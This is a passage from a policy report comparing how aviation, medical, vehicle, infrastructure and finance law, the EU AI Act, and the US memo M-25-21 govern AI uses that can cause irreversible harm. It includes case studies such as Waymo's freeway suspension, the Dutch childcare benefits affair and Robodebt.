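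A chatbot sold as a general assistant also usually falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, because that definition depends on the maker's intended use. This is true even when a user with chest pain asks the chatbot whether to call an ambulance. A company that sold the same model for diagnosing heart attacks would need authorisation. The worst outcome is the same in both cases, and the patient may not know which product has been reviewed.

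Duties for products that count as devices continue after sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, generally within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall. European law also requires assessment before sale. The EU AI Act adds duties, but amendments reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allow the Commission to limit them where product law protects people equally well.

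### Cars: permits in some places, recalls in others

Most countries in the UN's vehicle-approval system, including EU members, require approval before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It covers lane-keeping on motorways with someone ready to take over. A later amendment raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h.

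The UN is preparing a broader regulation for fully automated driving. A working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June. On that timetable, the regulation could not bind anyone before early 2027. It would not bind the United States, because the US has never joined the agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The draft requires tests, reports from cars in service, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

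American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The federal regulator can demand crash reports and force a recall, but it does not approve a driving system before sale. States fill part of this gap. California, for example, requires a permit to test or deploy driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict the permit. The department suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

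On November 11, 2026, California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from freeways before anyone was hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although the order applied only in California. Its cars kept driving in cities, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

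Waymo has a strong overall record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But Waymo has also had freeway incidents and two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles come from city streets and are weak evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway at speed. The miles are also too few to show much about its death rate. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving would lead to about three over the same distance. A company could do much better or somewhat worse than that by luck. California did not have to resolve these uncertainties, because it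 could withdraw the one use that had gone wrong and leave the rest.

The permit covers only cars that drive themselves. A car with driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while a person stays responsible, does not need one, though a mistake at the same speed can kill as many people.

### Power, water and nuclear plants

Reliability standards for the American high-voltage grid are binding, partly because of a software failure. In August 2003 an alarm program stalled in an Ohio control room, so operators did not notice that lines were failing, and about 50 million people lost power. Congress made the standards mandatory two years later. Grid companies must use certified operators and plan for the loss of any single large component, much as an aircraft must survive any single failure. Cybersecurity standards require them to control access to important systems, manage changes and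 report attacks. Auditors check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

All of this applies to a control room that uses AI, but very little of it addresses whether the AI gives good advice. The cybersecurity standards are meant to stop an intruder from tampering with a forecasting model, but an untampered model can still be wrong about a heatwave. Planning for the loss of one component also helps less if the same model misjudges fifty power stations at once.

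Guidance on that problem is voluntary for utilities. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend testing, human oversight and a way for systems to fail safely.

The rules for water are even weaker. Under a 2018 law, American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. In 2023 the EPA tried to have states examine cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued. No federal body has to approve an AI controller before it doses a town's drinking water with chlorine, although the utility must still meet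 limits on what the tap water contains.

A civil nuclear plant, unlike a nuclear weapon, operates under a public licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a change in advance if, for example, the change would more than minimally raise the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions. An AI system that controlled a reactor's emergency cooling would almost certainly meet that condition, while a program that searches maintenance records would not. The NRC also enforces a cybersecurity rule and can order a plant to shut down. The details are changing because an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations within eighteen months.

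### Finance: fast controls for mostly reversible harm

Few financial losses are irreversible in the sense used here, yet finance has some of the best-developed controls on automated action. Automated trading decisions take microseconds, so regulators require limits within the trading systems themselves. Since 2011, American brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to run automatic checks that block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes. EU law requires trading firms to test their algorithms and keep a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

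When the checks failed at Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. The firm nearly collapsed and a competitor bought it, but the market kept working.

Circuit breakers protect the market as a whole. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The rule applies whether a person or an algorithm caused the fall, so it did not need rewriting for AI.

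The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 of risks that individual firms' controls cannot catch, such as many firms depending on the same few AI suppliers or similar models trading in the same direction. It judged that existing rules dealt with many of the risks from AI but that authorities lacked data on how firms use it. The Board's reports are not binding. A financial crisis deep enough to cut off wages and food supplies would cause harm that money could not undo. No regulator tests AI models for their combined effect before firms adopt them.

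### Which features do the work?

The coverage test gives different answers within a single sector, so the table separates the well-covered uses from their neighbours.

| Use | Reaches the use? | Binds the actor? | Something required before use? | Outside check? | Punishes a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in a certified aircraft | Yes | Yes | Design approval | Yes, partly delegated | Yes |
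| The FAA's own traffic software | Yes, through internal procedures | Yes | Internal safety assessment | Not independent of the FAA | Weakly |
| US medical devices | Yes | Yes | Clearance or approval for most AI devices | Yes | Yes |
| General chatbots giving medical advice | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Rarely |
| Driverless cars in California | Yes | Yes | Permit | Yes | Yes |
| US driver-assistance software | Yes | Yes | Self-certification of the vehicle | Mostly after sale | Yes |
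| AI advice in grid control rooms | Partly | Yes | Security and change controls | Audits of those controls | Yes |
| AI in US water treatment | Partly | Yes | Risk assessment by the utility | Little | Partly |
| AI in nuclear safety systems | Yes | Yes | Approval for significant changes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated trading | Yes | Yes | Firm's own controls | Mostly afterwards | Yes |

Requiring approval before use does the most to prevent a first death, provided that applicants can fail. Aviation's billion-hour target has kept neural networks out of the most critical functions, even though no law bans them. Requiring a permit before use keeps nothing dangerous out if the agency grants one to everyone who fills in the form.

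Incident reporting matters because testing ends long before the rarest failures appear. A near miss on one aircraft can lead to a repair across the whole fleet, and regulators can learn from an accident even when its first victim cannot recover. But when a failure could disable a national grid or a banking system, the first report may come too late.

Regulators can suspend a product's use fastest when it requires a permit. California could use its existing authority to set a condition on Waymo's freeway driving, whereas a regulator that relies on recalls generally has to show that a product is defective or breaks a standard, and the product stays in use during the dispute.

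## What does the EU AI Act reach, and what does it exclude?

Sector laws, such as those for aviation, are older than the current AI systems they govern. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, was written for AI and applies in almost every sector. It places most duties on the provider, the company or public body that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. It places fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

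The EU AI Act covers governments as well as companies. Of the 25 uses it lists as high-risk, 11 belong to police forces, border authorities, courts or public benefits offices. Critics who call the Act commercial have a point about its origins, because the EU adopted it mainly under its power to regulate the single market. The Act's sharpest distinction is between military and national security purposes, which it excludes, and all other purposes. Companies and governments can each fall into either category.

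### The banned practices

Article 5 bans ten practices, including social scoring, building face databases by mass scraping of images, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Since December 2, 2026, the banned practices have also included making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and making child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

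Most of the Act's bans protect dignity, privacy and equal treatment, but a few could prevent irreversible harm. The bans on manipulating people and on exploiting their vulnerabilities apply only when the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so they might cover a chatbot that drives a vulnerable user to suicide. Another ban forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. None of the bans concerns weapons, pathogens or power stations.

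### High-risk systems by product

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it is sold.

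A safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, but the software is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

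The Act's requirements apply in full to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, although the Commission may limit requirements that duplicate product law. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, which covers cars, trains, marine equipment, farm vehicles and drones. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's law.

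The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2, 2028. For the other sectors, the legislators expect such requirements "in due course".

The Act reaches passenger aircraft even less directly. Annex I includes the EU's main aviation law only for drones, and a separate article requires the Commission to consider the Act's requirements when it writes other aviation rules. This indirect approach does little harm in sectors whose own law is as strict as aviation's, but where sector law is weaker, the Act adds nothing until the Commission writes the new rules.

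### High-risk systems by use

The other way to be high-risk is to have a purpose listed in Annex III, whatever product the system is part of. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Several entries involve irreversible harm:

- safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating or electricity supplies
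- software that ranks emergency calls or decides which emergency patients to treat first
- tools with which police weigh evidence or estimate whether someone will reoffend
- tools that help officials decide asylum applications

The European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so decision-support software is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if a person makes the final decision. Listed systems that do not profile people are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database.

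General assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's draft treats a system as high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. A company that excludes high-risk uses in all its materials can keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class, regardless of what people ask it.

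### The civilian uses that are missing

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and the European Commission's draft interprets the entry on infrastructure narrowly. The entry would cover only operators that a member state has formally designated as critical. If a government has not designated a small town's waterworks, an AI system that controls chlorine there would not be high-risk under this entry, even though an error could poison as many people as at a designated waterworks serving a town of the same size. The draft also excludes oil and hydrogen supply, safety components in nuclear power generation, and tools used only for cybersecurity. Nuclear plants have their own treaties and EU laws. The cybersecurity exclusion is harder to defend, because a faulty tool could miss an intruder who then shuts down a hospital's electricity.

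The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not automated trading or software that designs or runs biological experiments. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Its separate duties for general-purpose models cover part of the biological risk.

Before adding a use to the list, the Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This criterion comes close to this report's definition of irreversible use, but the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding a new area, such as financial markets or biological research, would require new legislation.

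Irreversibility also appears in the definition of a serious incident. A disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies only if it is both serious and irreversible, or if it causes another harm in the definition, such as death or serious injury. A three-day blackout that engineers repair might not qualify on its own.

### What a provider must do before sale

Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to complete these steps before selling it:

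1. Identify the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. Check that the training and test data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible.
3. Test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance.
4. Design it so that it keeps logs and so that a person can understand, override and stop it.
5. Write technical documentation, and instructions that state how accurate the system is.
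6. Set up a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Most systems on the Annex III list must also go into the EU database.

This list is demanding and meets the coverage test's requirement that something happen before use. Its weak point is the word "acceptable", since the Act sets no numerical target like aviation's for any use. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are behind schedule.

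Who checks a high-risk system depends on how it came to be classified as high-risk. A medical device usually goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Where the Act's own procedure applies, that body can run tests, demand the training data and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. It must refuse a certificate if the system fails the assessment.

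The Act currently provides for assessment by notified bodies, which are independent assessors, only for the biometric systems in Annex III. Providers of the other listed systems assess themselves unless product law also applies. For example, a company that makes software for ranking emergency calls checks its own documents and declares compliance. National authorities can inspect the system later, possibly after a patient has died.

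A company that breaches the Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000. A fine that small is a weak deterrent for a firm whose product could kill someone, though an authority can also order the product off the market. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a police force may face fines in one country but not in another.

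### The delay to the high-risk duties

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and took effect three days later, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Without it, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on August 2. Members of the European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

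| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to train staff in AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | The new bans on sexual images |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, 16 months late |
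| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for products in Annex I, a year late |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. These reasons have some force, since a duty to test a system means less without an agreed test. During the delay, companies can introduce systems with irreversible consequences without completing any of the six steps, unless another law requires something similar.

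COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that the transparency duties did start on time. They require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a generated image, which helps against deception but does little to protect a patient waiting for an ambulance. The legislators also postponed the article that defines high-risk systems. In effect, no system is legally high-risk yet, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that label, such as reporting serious incidents, do not yet apply to any system. Medical device law, data protection law and the other older rules still apply.

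Many systems will stay exempt for much longer. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that this exemption covers the whole model line, not just the units already sold. If a company sells one copy of a pump controller to a private water utility in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid making significant improvements to the design, which is a poor incentive for safety software.

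### What "exclusively" excludes

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to the Act's bans as well as its high-risk duties, so the Act does not stop an intelligence service from using social scoring for national security. The Act also does not apply when a system is not on the EU market but an EU army uses its output only for military purposes.

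The word "exclusively" describes the purpose of a particular sale or use. It does not describe the system, and the same software can be inside the Act in one organisation and outside it in another. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the legislators' explanation, which covers these combinations:

| Purpose for which the provider sold it | Purpose for which the buyer uses it | Does the Act apply? |
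|---|---|---|
| Military only | Military | No |
| Military only | Civilian or police, even temporarily | Yes, and the user must make sure the system complies |
| Military and civilian | Civilian | Yes |
| Military and civilian | Military | To the provider, but not to the army's use |
| Civilian only | Military | Not to the army's use |

The table shows that "exclusively" limits the exclusion much more for sellers than for armies. The Act still covers a company that sells a dual-use system, even if it has military customers, but an army can use any civilian system for attacks, with or without modifying it, and have no duty under the Act.

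The recital differs slightly from the article. It omits the article's word "exclusively", and its last sentence, read alone, might suggest that any military use takes a civilian system out of the Act altogether. But the article is the binding text, and its phrase "in so far" limits the exclusion to the military use. The difference could matter if an intelligence service and a police force shared a database search tool. Under the article's wording, the police would have to comply with the Act whatever the intelligence service did.

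The exclusion applies regardless of who uses the system. It covers a private contractor that flies surveillance drones for an army, as well as the army itself. It does not cover soldiers who use an AI system to plan flood relief, because the recital treats humanitarian work as a civilian purpose. Governments therefore cannot avoid the Act by assigning civilian work to soldiers. Private arms manufacturers are also outside the Act when they supply only armed forces.

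The legislators gave two kinds of reason. The first concerns who has the power to legislate, because national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The second concerns which law is suitable. For lethal force and other military activities, the recital calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework". For national security, it refers instead to operational needs and national rules.

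Neither Article 4(2) nor international law fully explains why the exclusion is so broad. Article 4(2) protects the choices of states, but the exclusion also exempts private companies that sell to them. International law limits how a state may attack, but it has no equivalent of the six steps a company must complete under the Act before selling a high-risk system.

### Do EU court rulings narrow the exclusion?

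Some lawyers, including Plixavra Vogiatzoglou in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), think the exclusion is broader than EU law allows. The EU's Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on communications data, it held that the national security exception covered only what governments did by themselves. When a state made private companies keep or hand over data, EU law applied. Vogiatzoglou argues that the legislators disregarded this distinction when they extended the exclusion to every type of entity, and that the Court's case law could override the Act.

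The argument is plausible but not conclusive. In 2020 the Court was interpreting an older law whose exclusion did not specify who carried out the activity. The AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private companies, so the Court would find it harder to rule that the Act applies to them. The legislators could also reply that they were free not to regulate military AI at all. However, a government that used the exclusion to make a telecoms company analyse its customers' calls would be in much the same position as the governments that lost in 2020.

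Other EU law limits the exclusion in the meantime. Vogiatzoglou notes that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can still apply when a security service uses personal data that private companies collected. This could matter a great deal for software that sorts suspects, but it would matter much less for a program that picks out buildings in satellite images, which contain little or no personal data.

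Separating national security from public security is even harder. The police protect public security, and the AI Act covers their work. The Court describes both in similar terms, as protecting the state's essential functions and society's basic interests, and terrorism can fall under either. As Verfassungsblog explains, the Court distinguishes them by the type of threat. National security concerns severe threats that are present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime.

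A company can hardly apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because the seriousness of a threat may change from month to month. Member states also have no common definition of national security. Civil society groups fear that governments will invoke it for ordinary border management, and the use of Pegasus spyware by some European governments gives them reason to. Until the Court rules on Article 2(3), the Commission and national authorities have to enforce its limits.

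Vogiatzoglou doubts that the exclusion will matter much in practice, because companies that sell to both police and security services would need separate versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. This overstates the burden, since a company could sell the compliant version to both. The argument also doesn't apply to companies that make only weapons, which never need a compliant version.

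### One drone model, three buyers

To judge the exclusion, suppose all the Act's duties are in effect and a company sells a navigation model, software that keeps a drone on course and steers it around obstacles.

The drone navigation company's first customer is a farm that sprays crops. The European Commission's draft treats software that uses a drone to forecast yields as posing no danger to people, but it counts spraying software as a possible safety component because it might fail to detect people nearby. Navigation software that could fly a drone into someone is a possible safety component for the same reason. It is therefore high-risk if EU law requires an outside assessment for that type of drone, but not otherwise. Even if it is high-risk, the company has almost no direct duties under the AI Act, because drones are in Section B. Its duties come from aviation law, including any AI requirements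 that the Commission adds there.

An army then buys the model and uses it, unmodified, to fly drones that drop explosives. The army has no duties under the Act. The company keeps whatever duties it had towards farms and gains none from the new sale. If the company builds a version only for armed forces, the Act never applies to that version. EU aviation law also stops applying, because it exempts aircraft on military, police and border-control missions for a state unless the state chooses otherwise. International humanitarian law still governs attacks with the drones.

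The third buyer is a border police force that wants to patrol a forest. Border control is not a military purpose, so the Act applies again. It still requires very little while the model only steers, because Annex III has no entry for flying. It requires more if the force adds software that detects people crossing the border, because Annex III lists that use. The European Commission would treat linked components with a joint high-risk purpose as one system.

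If the company sold the combination for border control, it has the provider's duties and must complete the six steps. If the police converted an ordinary drone themselves, they take on those duties. The steps don't require a notified body unless the system also identifies people by their faces or other biometric data. The same detection software would not be high-risk under the border-control entry if the force used it only to rescue people, but it would be if the force used it for both rescue and border control.

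On the Act's actual timetable, the border force has no duties under the high-risk rules before December 2, 2027. If the system is in service by then and its design does not change significantly, the force has until August 2, 2030 to comply. The government might also claim the national security exclusion, arguing that the patrol is a national security operation because a hostile neighbour is pushing migrants across the border.

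The AI Act imposes the most duties when the model is used to watch for migrants and the fewest when it is used to drop explosives. A mistake can be irreversible in all three cases, since a drone can kill a farm worker and a wrong alert can help to send a refugee back to danger. The Act requires nothing of the army, although the army is the only user that intends to kill with the model.

### Defence in other national AI laws

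South Korea and Italy also exclude defence and national security from their AI laws, though on different terms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, and leaves a presidential decree to specify which systems qualify. Read literally, the Korean law would still cover a civilian model that the army later adopts, because the model was not developed only for defence, whereas in the EU the army's purpose is enough to exclude its use. Much depends on how the Korean government writes the decree. Italy's 2025 AI law, which supplements the EU Act, excludes national security activities and the defence activities of the armed forces, but requires them to respect the fundamental rights in the Italian constitution. It does not add any test, licence or outside check for these activities before a system's first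 use.

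## What protects people from irreversible state decisions made with AI?

Police forces, immigration services and benefits offices use AI to help decide whom to arrest, detain or deport, and whose payments to stop. These decisions can take away years of someone's liberty, separate a child from its parents, or return a refugee to a country where the police will torture them. Much of the software looks administrative because it only ranks names or sorts files. The EU regulates such uses through the AI Act, while the US government relies mostly on a memorandum to its own agencies.

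### Live and retrospective face recognition in the EU

The AI Act's strictest police rule concerns live face recognition in public places, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Article 5 bans police from using it except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
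- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, a member state must first pass a law that allows it. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request permission within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. This is one of the few AI rules that require an outside check before each use.

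Wrongful arrests usually start when a detective runs a still from a security camera through a database days after the crime. The Act allows this as a high-risk use. Once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, police will generally need approval within 48 hours of such a search. They won't need approval to identify a suspect for the first time, which is when an innocent person enters the investigation, as long as they rely on objective facts linked to the offence.

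Two safeguards remain for that step. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of the match alone, and two trained people must each confirm the match. But EU or national legislators can waive the two-person rule for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

### Which police and border tools are high-risk

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives examples of high-risk software, including scores that predict whether a detained teenager will reoffend and tools that judge an informant's credibility or pick out possible suspects when a child goes missing. Software that matches bullets to guns, detects gunshots or spots weapons on camera is not on the list of high-risk police uses. The distinction depends mostly on whether the software assesses a person, which is a poor guide to how much harm an error can cause. A false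 gunshot alert sends armed officers to a street where they expect a shooter. In October 2025, a weapon detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff cancelled the alert, but police came anyway and handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint.

The Act's list also covers child protection poorly. It has no entry for deciding whether to remove a child from a family, although it includes some tools that courts use and tools that police use to estimate who might become a victim of crime. A score used only to decide whether a social worker visits a family may not be covered.

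The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classes software as high-risk if it scores a traveller's likelihood of overstaying or infers an asylum seeker's region of origin from recorded speech. The EU's asylum agency is developing a speech tool of this kind, according to Statewatch's *Cop out*. Software that only transcribes or translates the asylum interview is exempt as preparatory work. This exemption seems too broad, because asylum officials look for inconsistencies and may mistake a mistranslated date for a lie.

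An asylum seeker's main protection is still the right to appeal, which prevents irreversible harm only if the authorities wait for the result. Under EU rules that began to apply in June 2026, some rejected applicants have no automatic right to stay during an appeal and must ask a court for permission.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how police, migration and border authorities use high-risk AI. Benefits offices must register their high-risk systems publicly, but the European Commission's *Article 49* places police, migration and border systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. A defence lawyer who suspects that software produced the case against a client can't look it up. These entries also omit the description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of the user's assessment of its effect on fundamental rights. Some secrecy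 is reasonable, since a smuggler could exploit details of how a risk score works, but that hardly justifies hiding the system's existence.

### The American memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is a White House memorandum that binds federal agencies. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, safety or access to government services. The AI still counts as high-impact if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum presumes that a long list of uses is high-impact, including identifying suspects, predicting reoffending, assessing foreign nationals for asylum or detention, and detecting benefit fraud. The list also includes translation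 that directly informs a decision, which the EU's list does not.

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Write an impact assessment, have a colleague who did not work on the system review it, and name an official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
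5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to follow all these practices or stop using the system. An agency can skip them if an official records that a listed use isn't high-impact, or if its chief AI officer certifies a pilot of limited scale and duration. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, renew it yearly and publish a summary.

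Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons and military command systems. The memorandum applies to the military departments, and its list of high-impact uses mentions attacks that could injure people, but this exclusion means that entry covers little.

M-25-21 does well on the coverage test for action before use but badly for outside checks and penalties. The reviewer works for the agency, and the memorandum gives members of the public no rights, so a detainee can't sue an agency for skipping a test. The memorandum also doesn't bind state or local governments, which employ most American police officers and nearly all child protection workers.

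### How agencies complied in 2026

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by mid-April. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which make many of the decisions that can deprive people of their liberty, had published no update.

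In its July update, Homeland Security completed most of the missing entries for its more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department also removed some obligations by reclassifying tools. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity-checking tool for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence-plate tracker a pilot, although the tracker had been operating since September 2025. The inventory also shows that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public list included this use.

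FedScoop found in April that agencies rarely used waivers, and one of the few in use covered a document search tool that was not high-impact. The low number is not fully reassuring, because agencies have easier ways to avoid the requirements. An agency that uses a waiver must justify it to the budget office within a month, while Homeland Security downgraded a system or called it a pilot without a public explanation.

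The deadline still had some effect. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending, though it did not explain why. But in January, FedScoop reported, ICE agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from a photograph taken in the street, before the agency had finished assessing the app's impact. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* adds that the inventory does not show how a match in one system affects later decisions in others.

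### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. A foreign nationality raised the score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being shown the reasons for the scores. Many other families came under suspicion independently of the model, because investigators targeted everyone who used certain childminding agencies.

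When officials found a fault, even a missing signature, they often demanded that parents repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom officials labelled fraudsters could not repay in instalments. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

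Authorities placed more than 1,600 children of these parents in care between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency compared the parents with similar families and found no sign that the affair had raised the risk of such measures on average. It is therefore uncertain how many removals the affair caused, but any family it separated cannot recover the time apart.

The AI Act's high-risk duties would have prevented part of this if they had applied. The Act lists software that public bodies use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, so the tax administration would have had to check its data for bias, assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system publicly. Someone would probably have questioned the use of nationality. But the tax administration would have assessed its own model, because the Act doesn't require an outside assessment of benefits software.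 The Act also would not have softened the repayment rule, which ruined people over small mistakes regardless of how officials had found them.

Data protection law already restricted the use of nationality data. The Dutch regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for violating those restrictions, but the fine came years too late to help the families.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used cruder software. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared people's annual income from tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't produce old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.

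Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging the income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits and receives a demand for repayment.

The Australian government claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 430,000 people. It repaid what it had collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the authorities pursued them for debts.

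Officials' decisions were a cause as well as the arithmetic. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging needed a change in the law, but officials went ahead without one. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that debts based on averaging were invalid. The department kept sending demands and didn't appeal the rulings, which kept the question from reaching a court whose decision would have bound the department.

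A trial on old files with known payslips would have exposed the error quickly. Neither the AI Act nor the US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 would have required one, because Robodebt was not AI. The memo excludes systems that only follow rules set by people, and so does a recital of the AI Act. The European Commission would count a rules engine as part of a high-risk system if it were combined with an AI component, but a government that uses only simple rules falls outside the Act. A definition based on technology therefore leaves out software that can do just as much damage when it is used to make decisions about individuals.

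### Six months in jail for a photograph on a fake ID

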